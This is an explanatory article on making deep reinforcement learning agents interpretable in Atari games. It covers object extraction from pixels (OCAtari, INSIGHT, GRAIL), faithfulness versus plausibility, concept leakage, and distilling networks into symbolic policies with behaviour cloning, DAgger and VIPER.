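# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents with learned object states, symbolic policies and language models

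## What is a symbolic explanation of a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions with a neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent acted as it did. A symbolic explanation restates the agent's behaviour in terms people can read. It consists of a list of the objects in the scene, a short set of rules or an equation based on their properties, and often a few sentences of English from a language model. Researchers have tried this mostly on old Atari video games, where the pictures are simple and the score can serve as the reward.

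### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which ideally contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state. The policy π is the rule for choosing actions, and it gives either one action for each state or a probability π(a|s) for each action in that state. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one game, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

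Most training algorithms give near rewards more weight than distant ones. From time t onwards they work with the discounted return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent gains a little by being quick.

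Two further quantities describe how good a situation is under a given policy. The value V(s) is the average return the agent gets if it starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent starts in s, takes action a first regardless of the policy, and follows the policy after that. V(s) is therefore the average of the action values weighted by the policy's probabilities, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

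### Pong, and a network that plays it

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when it gets past its own. A game goes to 21 points, so its undiscounted return lies between −21 and 21. The agent has six actions, but the paddle only moves vertically, so each action moves it up, moves it down or leaves it still.

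The agent receives its input as pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so designers usually give the network several frames at once, which is called frame stacking. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), reduced each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 image and stacked the last four, giving the network 28,224 numbers per decision. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, turn those numbers into features, and a final layer gives one output per action. In DQN, each output is an estimate of Q(s,a), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random.

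Other agents output action probabilities directly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained networks with one output for each action and one more for V(s). These networks took one frame at a time and kept information about earlier frames in a memory layer instead of stacking frames. The softmax function converts the action scores z into probabilities by setting π(a|s) to e raised to the power of action a's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, even a small network like this has about 1.1 million weights.

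This example uses invented numbers for one Pong state, with heights running from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom. The ball is at 0.62, the agent's paddle at 0.50 and the opponent's paddle at 0.70, and the ball is moving towards the agent. The network's scores are 2.0 for down, 0.5 for stay and −1.0 for up, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. If the action values are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, then V(s) = 0.786 × 0.6 + 0.175 × 0.3 − 0.039 × 0.2, or about 0.52, so the agent is more likely than not to win the point.

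A symbolic policy for the same game might look like the following rule, also invented for illustration and much cruder than anything a researcher would extract from a trained network:

```
d = ball height − own paddle height
if d > 0.05:   move down
if d < −0.05:  move up
otherwise:     stay
```

In the state above, d = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, which is more than 0.05, so the paddle moves down. This is also the network's most likely action. The margin of 0.05 is about four pixels on an 84-pixel picture. The explanation in words is that the paddle moves down because the ball is well below it.

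### From pixels to a sentence

The older way of studying such a network is the saliency map, a heat map over the screen that marks where changing the pixels most alters the output. It shows roughly which region mattered, but a bright patch on the ball could reflect the ball's height, its speed or its distance from the paddle, and people tend to guess which. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps and found that only three were accompanied by further experimental evidence. A symbolic rule specifies the quantity and the threshold, so an experiment can show it to be wrong.

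Producing such a rule, and then a text explanation, takes several steps. Perception turns the pixels into a structured state, which describes the situation as named objects with properties. In Pong, this reduces the 28,224 pixel values to 24 numbers, which are the two coordinates of each of the three moving objects over four frames. The symbolic policy maps those numbers to an action. A language model then receives the policy, often with the values for one particular state, and writes the explanation. Many projects build only some of these steps. For instance, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of the Atari games that supply the objects directly. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, a system that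 combines all the steps.

Each step can fail while the others work correctly. Suppose the perception step confuses the two paddles and records the opponent's height, 0.70, as the agent's own. Then d = 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, and the rule moves the paddle up. The explanation "the paddle moves up because the ball is above it" correctly describes the rule's calculation but not what is on the screen.

The rule can also differ from the network even when perception is correct. When the ball is moving towards the opponent, for example, a network might hold still, while the rule keeps moving to match the ball's height because it has no term for the ball's direction. If the two choose the same action in 90 of 100 recorded states, their action agreement is 90% on those states, but it can be quite different on states outside the recording.

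The text can also be wrong. "The paddle moves down because the ball is dropping fast" is a plausible explanation in Pong, but the rule it describes doesn't include speed. Someone who reads only the sentence can't tell which step caused an error, and errors can accumulate across steps. If each of the three steps is right in 95 out of 100 states, all three may be right together in as few as 85.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

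The rule can serve as a surrogate, which helps people understand the network while the network continues to play. Alternatively, it can replace the network and control the paddle itself.

These aims are easy to confuse because the same procedure, training a network and then fitting a tree or a program to its choices, can serve both. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts the literature by how a readable policy was produced, and counts 34 works that learn a surrogate for an opaque policy and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. It places the method of *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) among the surrogates. That method starts with a neural network and uses it to guide the search for a short program that behaves similarly. But the goal was a program that drives a simulated racing car itself, and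 the researchers counted it as a success that their programs could drive more smoothly than the network and carry over more easily to environments outside the training set. In a surrogate, driving more smoothly than the network would be a defect, because the program would to that extent describe the network inaccurately.

The effect of editing a rule also depends on whether the rule or the network chooses the agent's actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distils networks into programs that people can explain and change. Widening the margin in the Pong rule from 0.05 to 0.10 changes how the agent plays if the rule chooses the actions, but if the network chooses them, the edit changes only the description of the network and probably makes it less accurate.

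Faithfulness to a network therefore matters only for surrogates, which describe a network that is still in control. If that network controls something important, a readable rule that departs from it misleads the people who rely on the rule. A policy that replaces the network has no network to misdescribe, so the natural question is how well it plays. Kohler and colleagues found that more readable policies do not necessarily earn less reward, and sometimes earn more.

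Replacing a neural policy with a symbolic one leaves the question of faithfulness partly open, both in the policy's inputs and in the language model's account of its rules. A neural network usually still produces the coordinates, and "ball height" is only a label until someone checks that the number follows the ball. The language model can also misreport a rule even when the rule is fully visible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. Their paper is about language processing, but the argument applies here too. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt.

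### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes a system's actions and what causes them. Actions are easier to check than causes, since one can run the rule and the network on the same states and count matches. But a network might steer by the opponent's paddle, which in ordinary play tends to follow the ball up and down. The rule steers by the ball, yet it might match this network almost every time over thousands of recorded states. An intervention test can reveal the difference. If only the ball is moved in the earlier state, from 0.62 up to 0.40, the rule switches to up because d is now −0.10. The network continues down because its input still has the opponent's paddle at 0.70. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating agreement as evidence of shared reasoning assumes that two models make the same predictions if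 and only if they reason in the same way. The network in this example violates that assumption. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will differ from it on some inputs, and it is useful to find out where and how often.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is true. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the computer's paddle more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. This explanation is convincing largely because a person might play that way. But their saliency maps indicated that, while lining up the shot, the network responded to little besides its own paddle, hardly even to the ball. They concluded that it had learned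 a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. This less flattering explanation may well be nearer the truth, though it too depends on interpreting a heat map. Asking people which explanation they find better would not settle which is true because, as Jacovi and Goldberg insist, human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone has to act on it. The danger is greatest at the last step of the chain, where a language model writes the explanation, because language models can write fluent, sensible-sounding prose about almost anything.

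Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the policy's action by hand. The term comes from Lipton (2016), who asks in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* whether a person given the input and the model's parameters could step through every calculation in reasonable time. The Pong rule takes one subtraction and at most two comparisons, while the network of Greydanus and colleagues takes well over a million multiplications for the same decision. Lipton notes that a model can be large even if a single prediction takes little work. A decision tree ten levels deep may hold 1,023 tests, but each decision uses at most ten of them. Kohler and colleagues measured both size and work without human subjects. They wrote every policy out as plain step-by-step code, then measured its size in bytes and the time it took to compute an action.

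No type of model is automatically simulatable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network, which is why Lipton does not call any of them intrinsically interpretable. A policy can also be easy to simulate without being faithful to the network it is meant to explain. For example, "always move up" takes no arithmetic, but it is a nearly useless account of the network in the worked state, where the network moves up only about one time in 25.

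## How are objects and their properties learned from pixels?

The Pong rule in the previous section uses the heights of the ball and the paddle, but the agent receives only pixels. In an Atari game, a researcher can read the positions from the game's memory. Elsewhere, a neural network has to find the objects in the image. It can learn to do this without labels, by reconstructing the image from a few parts, or with labels from a large pretrained vision model.

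### Reading positions from the game

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which must include the position of Pong's ball. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) decoded these bytes for 44 games. They began with a detector that finds objects by their colour and where they can appear on the screen. They ran it while people, random agents and trained networks played the games, and looked for bytes whose values changed with an object's position. They also altered bytes and watched what moved on the screen. Some values need further decoding. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height partly as a category instead of a coordinate. The finished program lists each object's category, position, size and colour, and runs about 50 times faster than the colour detector.

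To check the lists, the researchers compared them with the colour detector's output, counting two detections as the same object if their centres lay within five pixels. Precision is the share of listed objects that are really there, recall is the share of real objects that are listed, and the F-score combines the two. Memory reading averaged an F-score of 93.9 out of 100 over seven games. Some of the disagreement comes from objects that are in memory but not visible on screen, such as the blinking ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Listing these objects helps with tracking but makes it harder to explain a network that plays from pixels, because a rule might cite a ghost missing from the current frame. OCAtari also treats walls and mazes as background, so a rule over its objects cannot mention the wall that made Ms. Pac-Man turn.

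*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 of the games from scratch and stores their objects as named variables, so nobody has to decode memory. The object lists leave out internal quantities such as respawn counters. The rewritten games run on a graphics processor, where an agent can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes from object lists, or in under an hour from pixels. Intervention tests are also much easier because researchers can change almost anything in the games, including the positions of Kangaroo's ladders, which the original game does not keep in memory. But small differences in timing and collisions remain, and a network trained on the original game does not transfer directly to the rewrite. Researchers who want to explain an existing Atari network therefore still need OCAtari, or have to train a new network.

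### Discovering objects without labels

Outside games, there is usually no memory to read. SPACE and slot attention, both from 2020, learn objects from unlabelled pictures. SPACE divides the picture into a grid, and each cell can propose an object with a position, a size and a code for its appearance. A decoder then redraws the picture from the proposals and a background, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn picture and the original. In slot attention, a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for parts of the picture, and each slot helps to redraw the part assigned to it. The numbers in a slot have no names, so a further step is needed before a rule can refer to "ball height".

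Small objects are hard to learn because a network can reconstruct a frame almost perfectly without them. A ten-pixel ball, for example, covers 0.03% of a 210 × 160 frame. On the seven games above, SPACE had an average F-score of 31.5, with 10.7 on Pong and 0.4 on Ms. Pac-Man. SPOC, a later method that adds motion and continuity over time as training signals, averaged 77.3 and reached 90.5 on Ms. Pac-Man, slightly above the score for memory reading.

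Luo and colleagues tested how the method of extracting objects affects game scores. After three million training steps on Pong, a policy network using SPACE's objects scored −20.6, close to the worst possible score of −21. A network using slot attention scored 17.2, and one using coordinates from the team's own perception module scored 19.7. In an earlier comparison after one million steps, the team's coordinates gave the best score of the three in seven of nine games, while slot attention scored best in Breakout and Seaquest.

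Speed also matters, because an agent must identify the objects at every training step. On Pong, the SPACE agent took 50 milliseconds per decision, the slot-attention agent took 40, and INSIGHT, Luo and colleagues' system, took 2. Ten million consecutive decisions would take almost six days at 50 milliseconds each and under six hours at 2.

### INSIGHT's perception module

INSIGHT is fast because it uses large vision models only once, to label a set of recorded frames. It then trains a small network on these labels, which is a form of distillation. The procedure has four stages.

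1. **Recording.** A neural agent trains for ten million steps. Near the end of training, the researchers save 10,000 consecutive frames, so the recording shows the game as a competent player meets it.
2. **Labelling.** FastSAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines the objects in the first frame, and the researchers discard outlines with a confidence below 0.9. DeAot, a tracking model, follows the remaining objects through the video so that each keeps its identity. FastSAM runs again every tenth frame to pick up new arrivals. Once the collection of objects is complete, DeAot tracks them all again from the first frame.
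3. **Pretraining.** A network with three convolutional layers takes four stacked 84 × 84 frames and predicts whether each object is present, where its centre is, and how wide and high it is. There is room for 256 objects, which gives 256 × 4 × 2 = 2,048 coordinates over the four frames.
4. **Refinement.** The network keeps training while the agent learns to play, so the reward influences it too.

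Pretraining minimizes the sum of three losses, L_cnn = L_exist + L_coor + L_size. For object j, let c_j be 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p_j be the network's predicted probability that it is present. With the focusing exponent set to 2, as in the experiments, and the usual minus sign, which the paper's formula omits, the existence loss for one picture is

L_exist = −Σ_j w_j [c_j (1 − p_j)² log p_j + (1 − c_j) p_j² log(1 − p_j)]

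The squared factors concentrate training on mistakes. If an object is present and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss before weighting is about 0.001, but at 0.2 it is about 1.03. The weight w_j is larger for rare objects. Without it, the network could achieve a low loss in BeamRider by always predicting that torpedoes are absent, since they seldom appear.

The coordinate loss adds up the distances between the labelled and predicted centres, with the predictions marked by hats:

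L_coor = Σ_j c_j (|x_j − x̂_j| + |y_j − ŷ_j|)

Positions run from 0 to 1 across the screen. The factor c_j removes absent objects, which have no position to predict. L_size has the same form, with width and height in place of x and y.

Luo and colleagues compared the labels from FastSAM and DeAot with OCAtari's object lists. The F-scores were 97.5 on Pong, 86.5 on Space Invaders and 46.5 on Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, recall was 97.8 but precision was only 30.5, so the vision models detected nearly every object on OCAtari's list, while about seven in ten of the objects they detected were not on it. Some of the extras may be real features that OCAtari treats as background. Either way, the policy has many more candidate variables than it needs. These scores cover only the labels, and the small network makes further errors when it learns to reproduce them.

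### Does playing the game improve the coordinates?

During refinement, two policies train alongside the perception network. A neural policy plays the game, using the perception network's internal features as its input. The symbolic policy, an equation over the predicted coordinates, learns to imitate it. (How well they play belongs to the later section on joint training.) The full loss is

L = L_PPO + L_ng + λ_reg L_reg + λ_cnn L_cnn

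L_PPO comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions with better-than-expected results more likely. L_ng measures how far the equation's action probabilities are from the neural policy's, and L_reg keeps the equation short. L_cnn is the pretraining loss, still computed on the labelled frames, with a weight λ_cnn of 2.

To test refinement, Luo and colleagues trained a variant with the perception network frozen after pretraining. The table gives each version's average coordinate error as a percentage of the screen's width or height, first for all objects and then only for those the policy uses.

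| Game | All objects: frozen | All objects: refined | Policy's objects: frozen | Policy's objects: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Qbert | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
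| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Refinement reduced the error across all objects only in Pong and increased it in seven games. For the objects the policy uses, it reduced the error in eight games but more than doubled it in Breakout. Luo and colleagues conclude on their project page that policy learning improves accuracy on relevant objects at the expense of irrelevant ones.

The last two columns are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The "relevant" objects are those that symbolic regression, which fits the equation, identifies as critical. Each variant learns its own equation, so the frozen and refined versions may be scored on different objects. Fitting a short equation may also favor objects whose coordinates are already reliable. The error could then fall because the policy uses those objects, even if no object's coordinates became more accurate.

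Luo and colleagues also trained the equation directly on reward, with no neural policy to imitate, and the two kinds of error were almost identical in every game. They take this to mean that reward cannot improve the coordinates without the neural policy's guidance. But the two errors would also match if those equations used nearly every object, since almost none would be filtered out. Scoring every variant on one fixed list of objects, such as the ball and both paddles in Pong, would show which explanation is right. The improvement in Pong is probably real, because its error over all objects halved, and that error does not depend on which objects are selected. The paper's pictures also show that the network locates some objects, including Pong's ball, better after refinement.

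In Pong, an error of 1.3% of the screen is about one pixel on the 84-pixel picture, well inside the invented rule's margin of 0.05. The refined error is between four and five pixels in Breakout and about twelve in Freeway, so a rule that depends on a gap of a few pixels is unreliable in those games.

### Concept leakage

A coordinate can be accurate on average and still give a misleading explanation of what the agent did. Suppose the ball is at 0.62 and the agent's paddle at 0.58. The difference is 0.04, so the Pong rule keeps the paddle still. Now suppose the perception network has learned to add 0.02 to the ball's height whenever the opponent's paddle is low. The difference becomes 0.06 and the paddle moves down. An explanation based on the rule would still cite the ball's height, even though the paddle moved only because the opponent's paddle was low. The error is under two pixels and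 occurs only in some states, so it would barely change an average like those in the table.

This is concept leakage, and most of the research on it concerns concept bottleneck models. These are classifiers that first predict human-named concepts, such as "has a red beak", and then predict the label from the concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage with mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks when

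I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ the predicted value and Y the label. For a game agent, Y would be the action. In the example, the predicted ball height is a better guide to the action than the true ball height. A prediction can also leak information about other concepts, as it does here about the opponent's paddle. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what a concept's predicted probability reveals about the label once the plain yes-or-no answer is known. Conditioning in this way can expose leakage even when a prediction is so noisy that it carries less information overall than the true value.

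Several features of INSIGHT's training work against leakage. L_cnn pulls the coordinates back towards the labels throughout policy learning. The system masks the coordinates of absent objects, which could otherwise carry any signal, and clips the rest to the range from 0 to 1. It also multiplies the equation's output by ten, so a small change in a coordinate can change the action, which reduces the incentive to distort positions. But L_cnn applies only to the recorded frames, and only in the last of several passes over each batch of new experience. In the other passes, the reward changes the network's shared layers without a coordinate loss to constrain them. Luo and colleagues chose this schedule because applying L_cnn and L_ng in every pass hurt performance.

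Freezing the perception network would stop the reward from shaping the coordinates, but it might not stop leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor before the classifier. The classifier had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The predicted probabilities of these concepts reveal more about the parity of a 9 than the true answers do, because a 9 looks somewhat like a 4, and the classifier could exploit that. Similarly, if a frozen network's error in locating the ball depends on where the paddle is, a policy could learn to use that error.

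*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that models leak more when the training loss puts less weight on getting the concepts right. According to the paper, leakage is impossible when concepts are learned separately from the task and converted to yes-or-no values before the classifier receives them. Coordinates are harder to protect this way, because a shift of two pixels would remain even after rounding to whole pixels.

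High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". The paper proposes a score that compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label, starting with concepts that should be nearly irrelevant. If the learned concepts predict the label better, the difference counts as leakage.

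A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts do not explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, each trained once, and found task leakage of 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs that are more flexible, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth model's leakage is low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

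INSIGHT's coordinate errors cannot show whether its coordinates leak information beyond the objects' positions. A researcher could test this in a game by correcting for harmless constant offsets, then giving the finished equation OCAtari's positions instead of the predicted ones. If the prediction errors are only noise, the equation's actions should match the neural policy's more often. If they match less often, the errors carried information that the policy used.

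### From coordinates to relations

People usually explain a move with relations, such as the ball being below the paddle or an enemy being near, rather than with coordinates. A rule that uses these relations needs a definition of them. Subtracting coordinates is enough to define "below", but "near" needs a threshold, and the right definition can depend on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only on the ladder's own platform, while in Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, a diver can be to the left at any depth. SCoBots, a system covered later, uses relations that people specify in advance.

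Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, had a language model draft the definitions and then fitted them to each game. The language model, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short Python function for each relation. The function takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and returns a truth value from 0 to 1. A small neural network with the same two inputs then learns the version that the agent's logical rules use. Its training loss is

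L = L_RL + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_CA

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss. L_CA, the alignment loss, compares the learned function with the language model's draft at 49 × 49 = 2,401 offsets. The weight c sets how strongly the draft counts, and the bracketed term can reduce its influence as training goes from step t = 0 to step T. Without the draft, the reward would not prevent the agent from learning "left" and "right" the wrong way round.

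The first experiments removed all enemies, and only the logical rules controlled the agent. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,683 | 983 | – |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GPT-4o, then fitted (GRAIL) | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
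| Claude, then fitted (GRAIL) | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
| No definitions, pixel network | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |

In Kangaroo, combining the draft with fitting nearly matched the hand-written definitions, while either one alone fell far short. In the other two games, learning from reward alone did about as well as GRAIL with Claude and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o.

With the enemies restored, a neural policy shared control with the rules. In Seaquest, Shindo and colleagues found that only GRAIL agents rescued all six divers. The agent using GPT-4o's drafts did so about once per game but scored 334 points, while the system with hand-written relations never did so but scored 4,706. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child at the top 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the system with hand-written relations.

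The fitted relations also drift from what their names mean, and they must for the agent to play well. In Kangaroo, the agent reached its goal more often as the learned functions moved further from the drafts. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean left of a flag that is still some way ahead, which makes sense because the skier has to turn early. Other changes were mistakes. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was true for a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" favored the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. Shindo and colleagues saw such errors mostly when the alignment weight was too low.

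This is close to leakage, since the reward has changed what a word means. It is easier to catch, though, because each function has only two inputs and no access to a third object's position, so a researcher can plot the whole function as a heat map. A reader who sees only the rule "go right if left of the ladder" would still take the words in their ordinary sense. GRAIL also gets its objects from OCAtari, so it has not had to handle perception errors.

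### Absolute or relative positions

Another approach gives the policy relative positions from the start. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, chose one anchor object per game, usually the player, and subtracted its position and velocity from those of every object. These inputs stay the same when everything on the screen shifts by the same amount, so the policy does not have to relearn a response at every location.

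The agents trained on 13 Atari games. Their scores are averages of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Relative inputs raised the score from 0.54 to 1.10 with a transformer, a network suited to sets of objects, and from 0.62 to 0.77 with a simpler network. A pixel network scored 0.69. A few games account for much of the transformer's larger gain, especially Asterix, where its in-game score rose from about 11,000 to 214,000.

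In Pong, the transformer scored 13 with relative inputs and 18 with absolute ones. The researchers suspect that the lack of absolute positions hurt it, since the paddle's position relative to itself is always zero and the agent can't directly read where its paddle is. But when they hid the opponent, the transformer with absolute inputs fell from 18 to −20, while the one with relative inputs scored 14. The agent with absolute inputs had evidently been relying on the opponent's paddle to position its own, as in the example in the previous section, which could not be seen from its score in the normal game.

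The choice of anchor strongly affects performance. In Tag, a test game in which the agent chases a moving target, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor, 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object as anchor, and 1.8 with absolute positions. The researchers picked each anchor by hand and assumed perfect object detection.

These results favour relative positions for a symbolic policy that replaces the network, and relative positions are also closer to how people describe a game. But a surrogate must reproduce the network's weaknesses. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture slightly, the pixel network lost 88% of its score. A rule that uses only relative positions would choose the same actions before and after the shift, so it would not reproduce this weakness.

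## How is a symbolic policy copied from a trained network?

Once the perception step supplies a list of objects, a researcher can fit a symbolic policy by treating the trained network as an expert to imitate. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The network plays some games while the researcher records each state and the network's action. A standard learning algorithm then fits a tree, a set of rules or an equation that predicts the action from the state.

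### Why small errors compound

If the copy has a 2% chance of disagreeing with the expert independently at each step, its chance of playing 100 steps without deviating is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A deviation matters because it changes the states that follow. In Pong, one wrong move may leave the paddle lower than the expert would ever have it at that moment, and the recording has no example of what to do from there. The copy's error rate then rises above 2%, and more errors take it even further from the recorded states.

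The same reasoning gives a worst-case bound. Let an episode last T steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's error rate on the expert's states. At each step the copy first leaves the expert's path with a probability of at most ε, and it can then lose at most T. Adding this up over T steps gives

return lost ≤ εT²

With T = 100 and an error rate of ε = 0.02, the bound is 200, which is twice the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10.

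The bound can be too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a copy for giving low probability to the expert's action. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the copy's and the expert's episodes is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded episodes. For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.034 for any episode length. But the guarantee requires the expert to be among the candidates, and a small tree can rarely reproduce a network with a million weights exactly.

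DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains the copy on states that the copy itself reaches. The algorithm comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), where the experts were a person steering in a kart-racing game and a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. The loop starts with a cloned policy. That policy plays, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learning algorithm then fits a new policy to all the examples collected so far, and that policy plays the next round. After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the policy that did best in validation. The main advantage, according to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), is that the learner is taught to recover from its past mistakes. A trained network can label millions of states without tiring as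 a person would.

DAgger's bound is

return lost ≤ uTε_N + Õ(1)

Here u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε_N is the error of the best available policy on the data from all N rounds. The last term is a remainder that, given enough rounds, grows no faster than a logarithm. With T = 100, u = 2 and ε_N = 0.02, the main term is 4. If the chosen form of policy is too simple to imitate the expert, ε_N stays large however many rounds the loop runs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this objection to extracted trees, which perform badly when no tree approximates the expert well.

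A copy's errors compound only if the copy chooses the actions. With a surrogate, the network still chooses them and determines which states come next, so one wrong prediction does not cause another. A surrogate of ordinary play should be fitted to the states the network itself visits, because a small tree that must also fit states reached through the copy's mistakes has less capacity left for the network's own. The extra states are still useful for learning how the network would act in unusual positions.

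### VIPER: concentrating on the states that matter

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which makes a decision tree concentrate on states where a wrong action is expensive. It gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

where both values come from the expert. This is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then following the expert again.

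If a state has two actions with values of 10 and 9.9, and the expert takes the better one, then V(s) = 10 and the weight is 0.1. A state with action values of 10 and 2 has a weight of 8, so VIPER draws it 80 times as often. If a recording has 100 states of weight 0.1 and one of weight 8, the 100 states have a total weight of 10, and the one state makes up about 44% (8/18) of the training sample.

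The full procedure is DAgger with a resampling step:

```
data = empty
policy = expert network
repeat N times:
    play M games with policy
    label each state reached with the expert's action; add it to data
    sample = states drawn from data with probability proportional to w(s)
    policy = decision tree fitted to sample
return the tree that did best in cross-validation
```

The tree-fitting algorithm, CART, repeatedly picks the feature and threshold that best separate the actions. Resampling the training data according to the weights accounts for them without changing CART.

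Bastani and colleagues proved that the return a copy loses equals the expected sum, over the states it visits, of V(s) minus the value of the action it takes. Training the copy to minimize this difference removes the factor u from DAgger's bound. When one mistake forfeits all later reward, as when a balanced pole falls over, u can be as large as T, which makes DAgger's bound quadratic in T again. The improved guarantee requires a convex loss, which trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

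The weight is also crude when there are more than two actions. If the action values are 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8, even though confusing the two good actions reduces the value by only 0.1. If the expert outputs probabilities and no action values, VIPER uses log π(a|s) in place of Q(s,a). In the Pong state from the first section, where the most and least likely actions had probabilities of 0.786 and 0.039, the weight would be about 3.0. This measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which does not always match how much the choice affects the return.

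Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show that the policy that agrees most often with an expert may not earn the highest return. A door near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end gives a slightly smaller one. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always goes left matches the expert everywhere except at the door, walks past it and receives no reward. A policy that always goes right differs from the expert at every step but the last and receives almost the full reward. Counting disagreements favours the first policy, while weighting them by how much reward they lose favours the second. The second policy is the better replacement for the expert, but as an explanation of the expert it is wrong about nearly every move. There is a milder trade-off between agreement and return when a tree is too small to match the network everywhere, and VIPER prioritises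 return.

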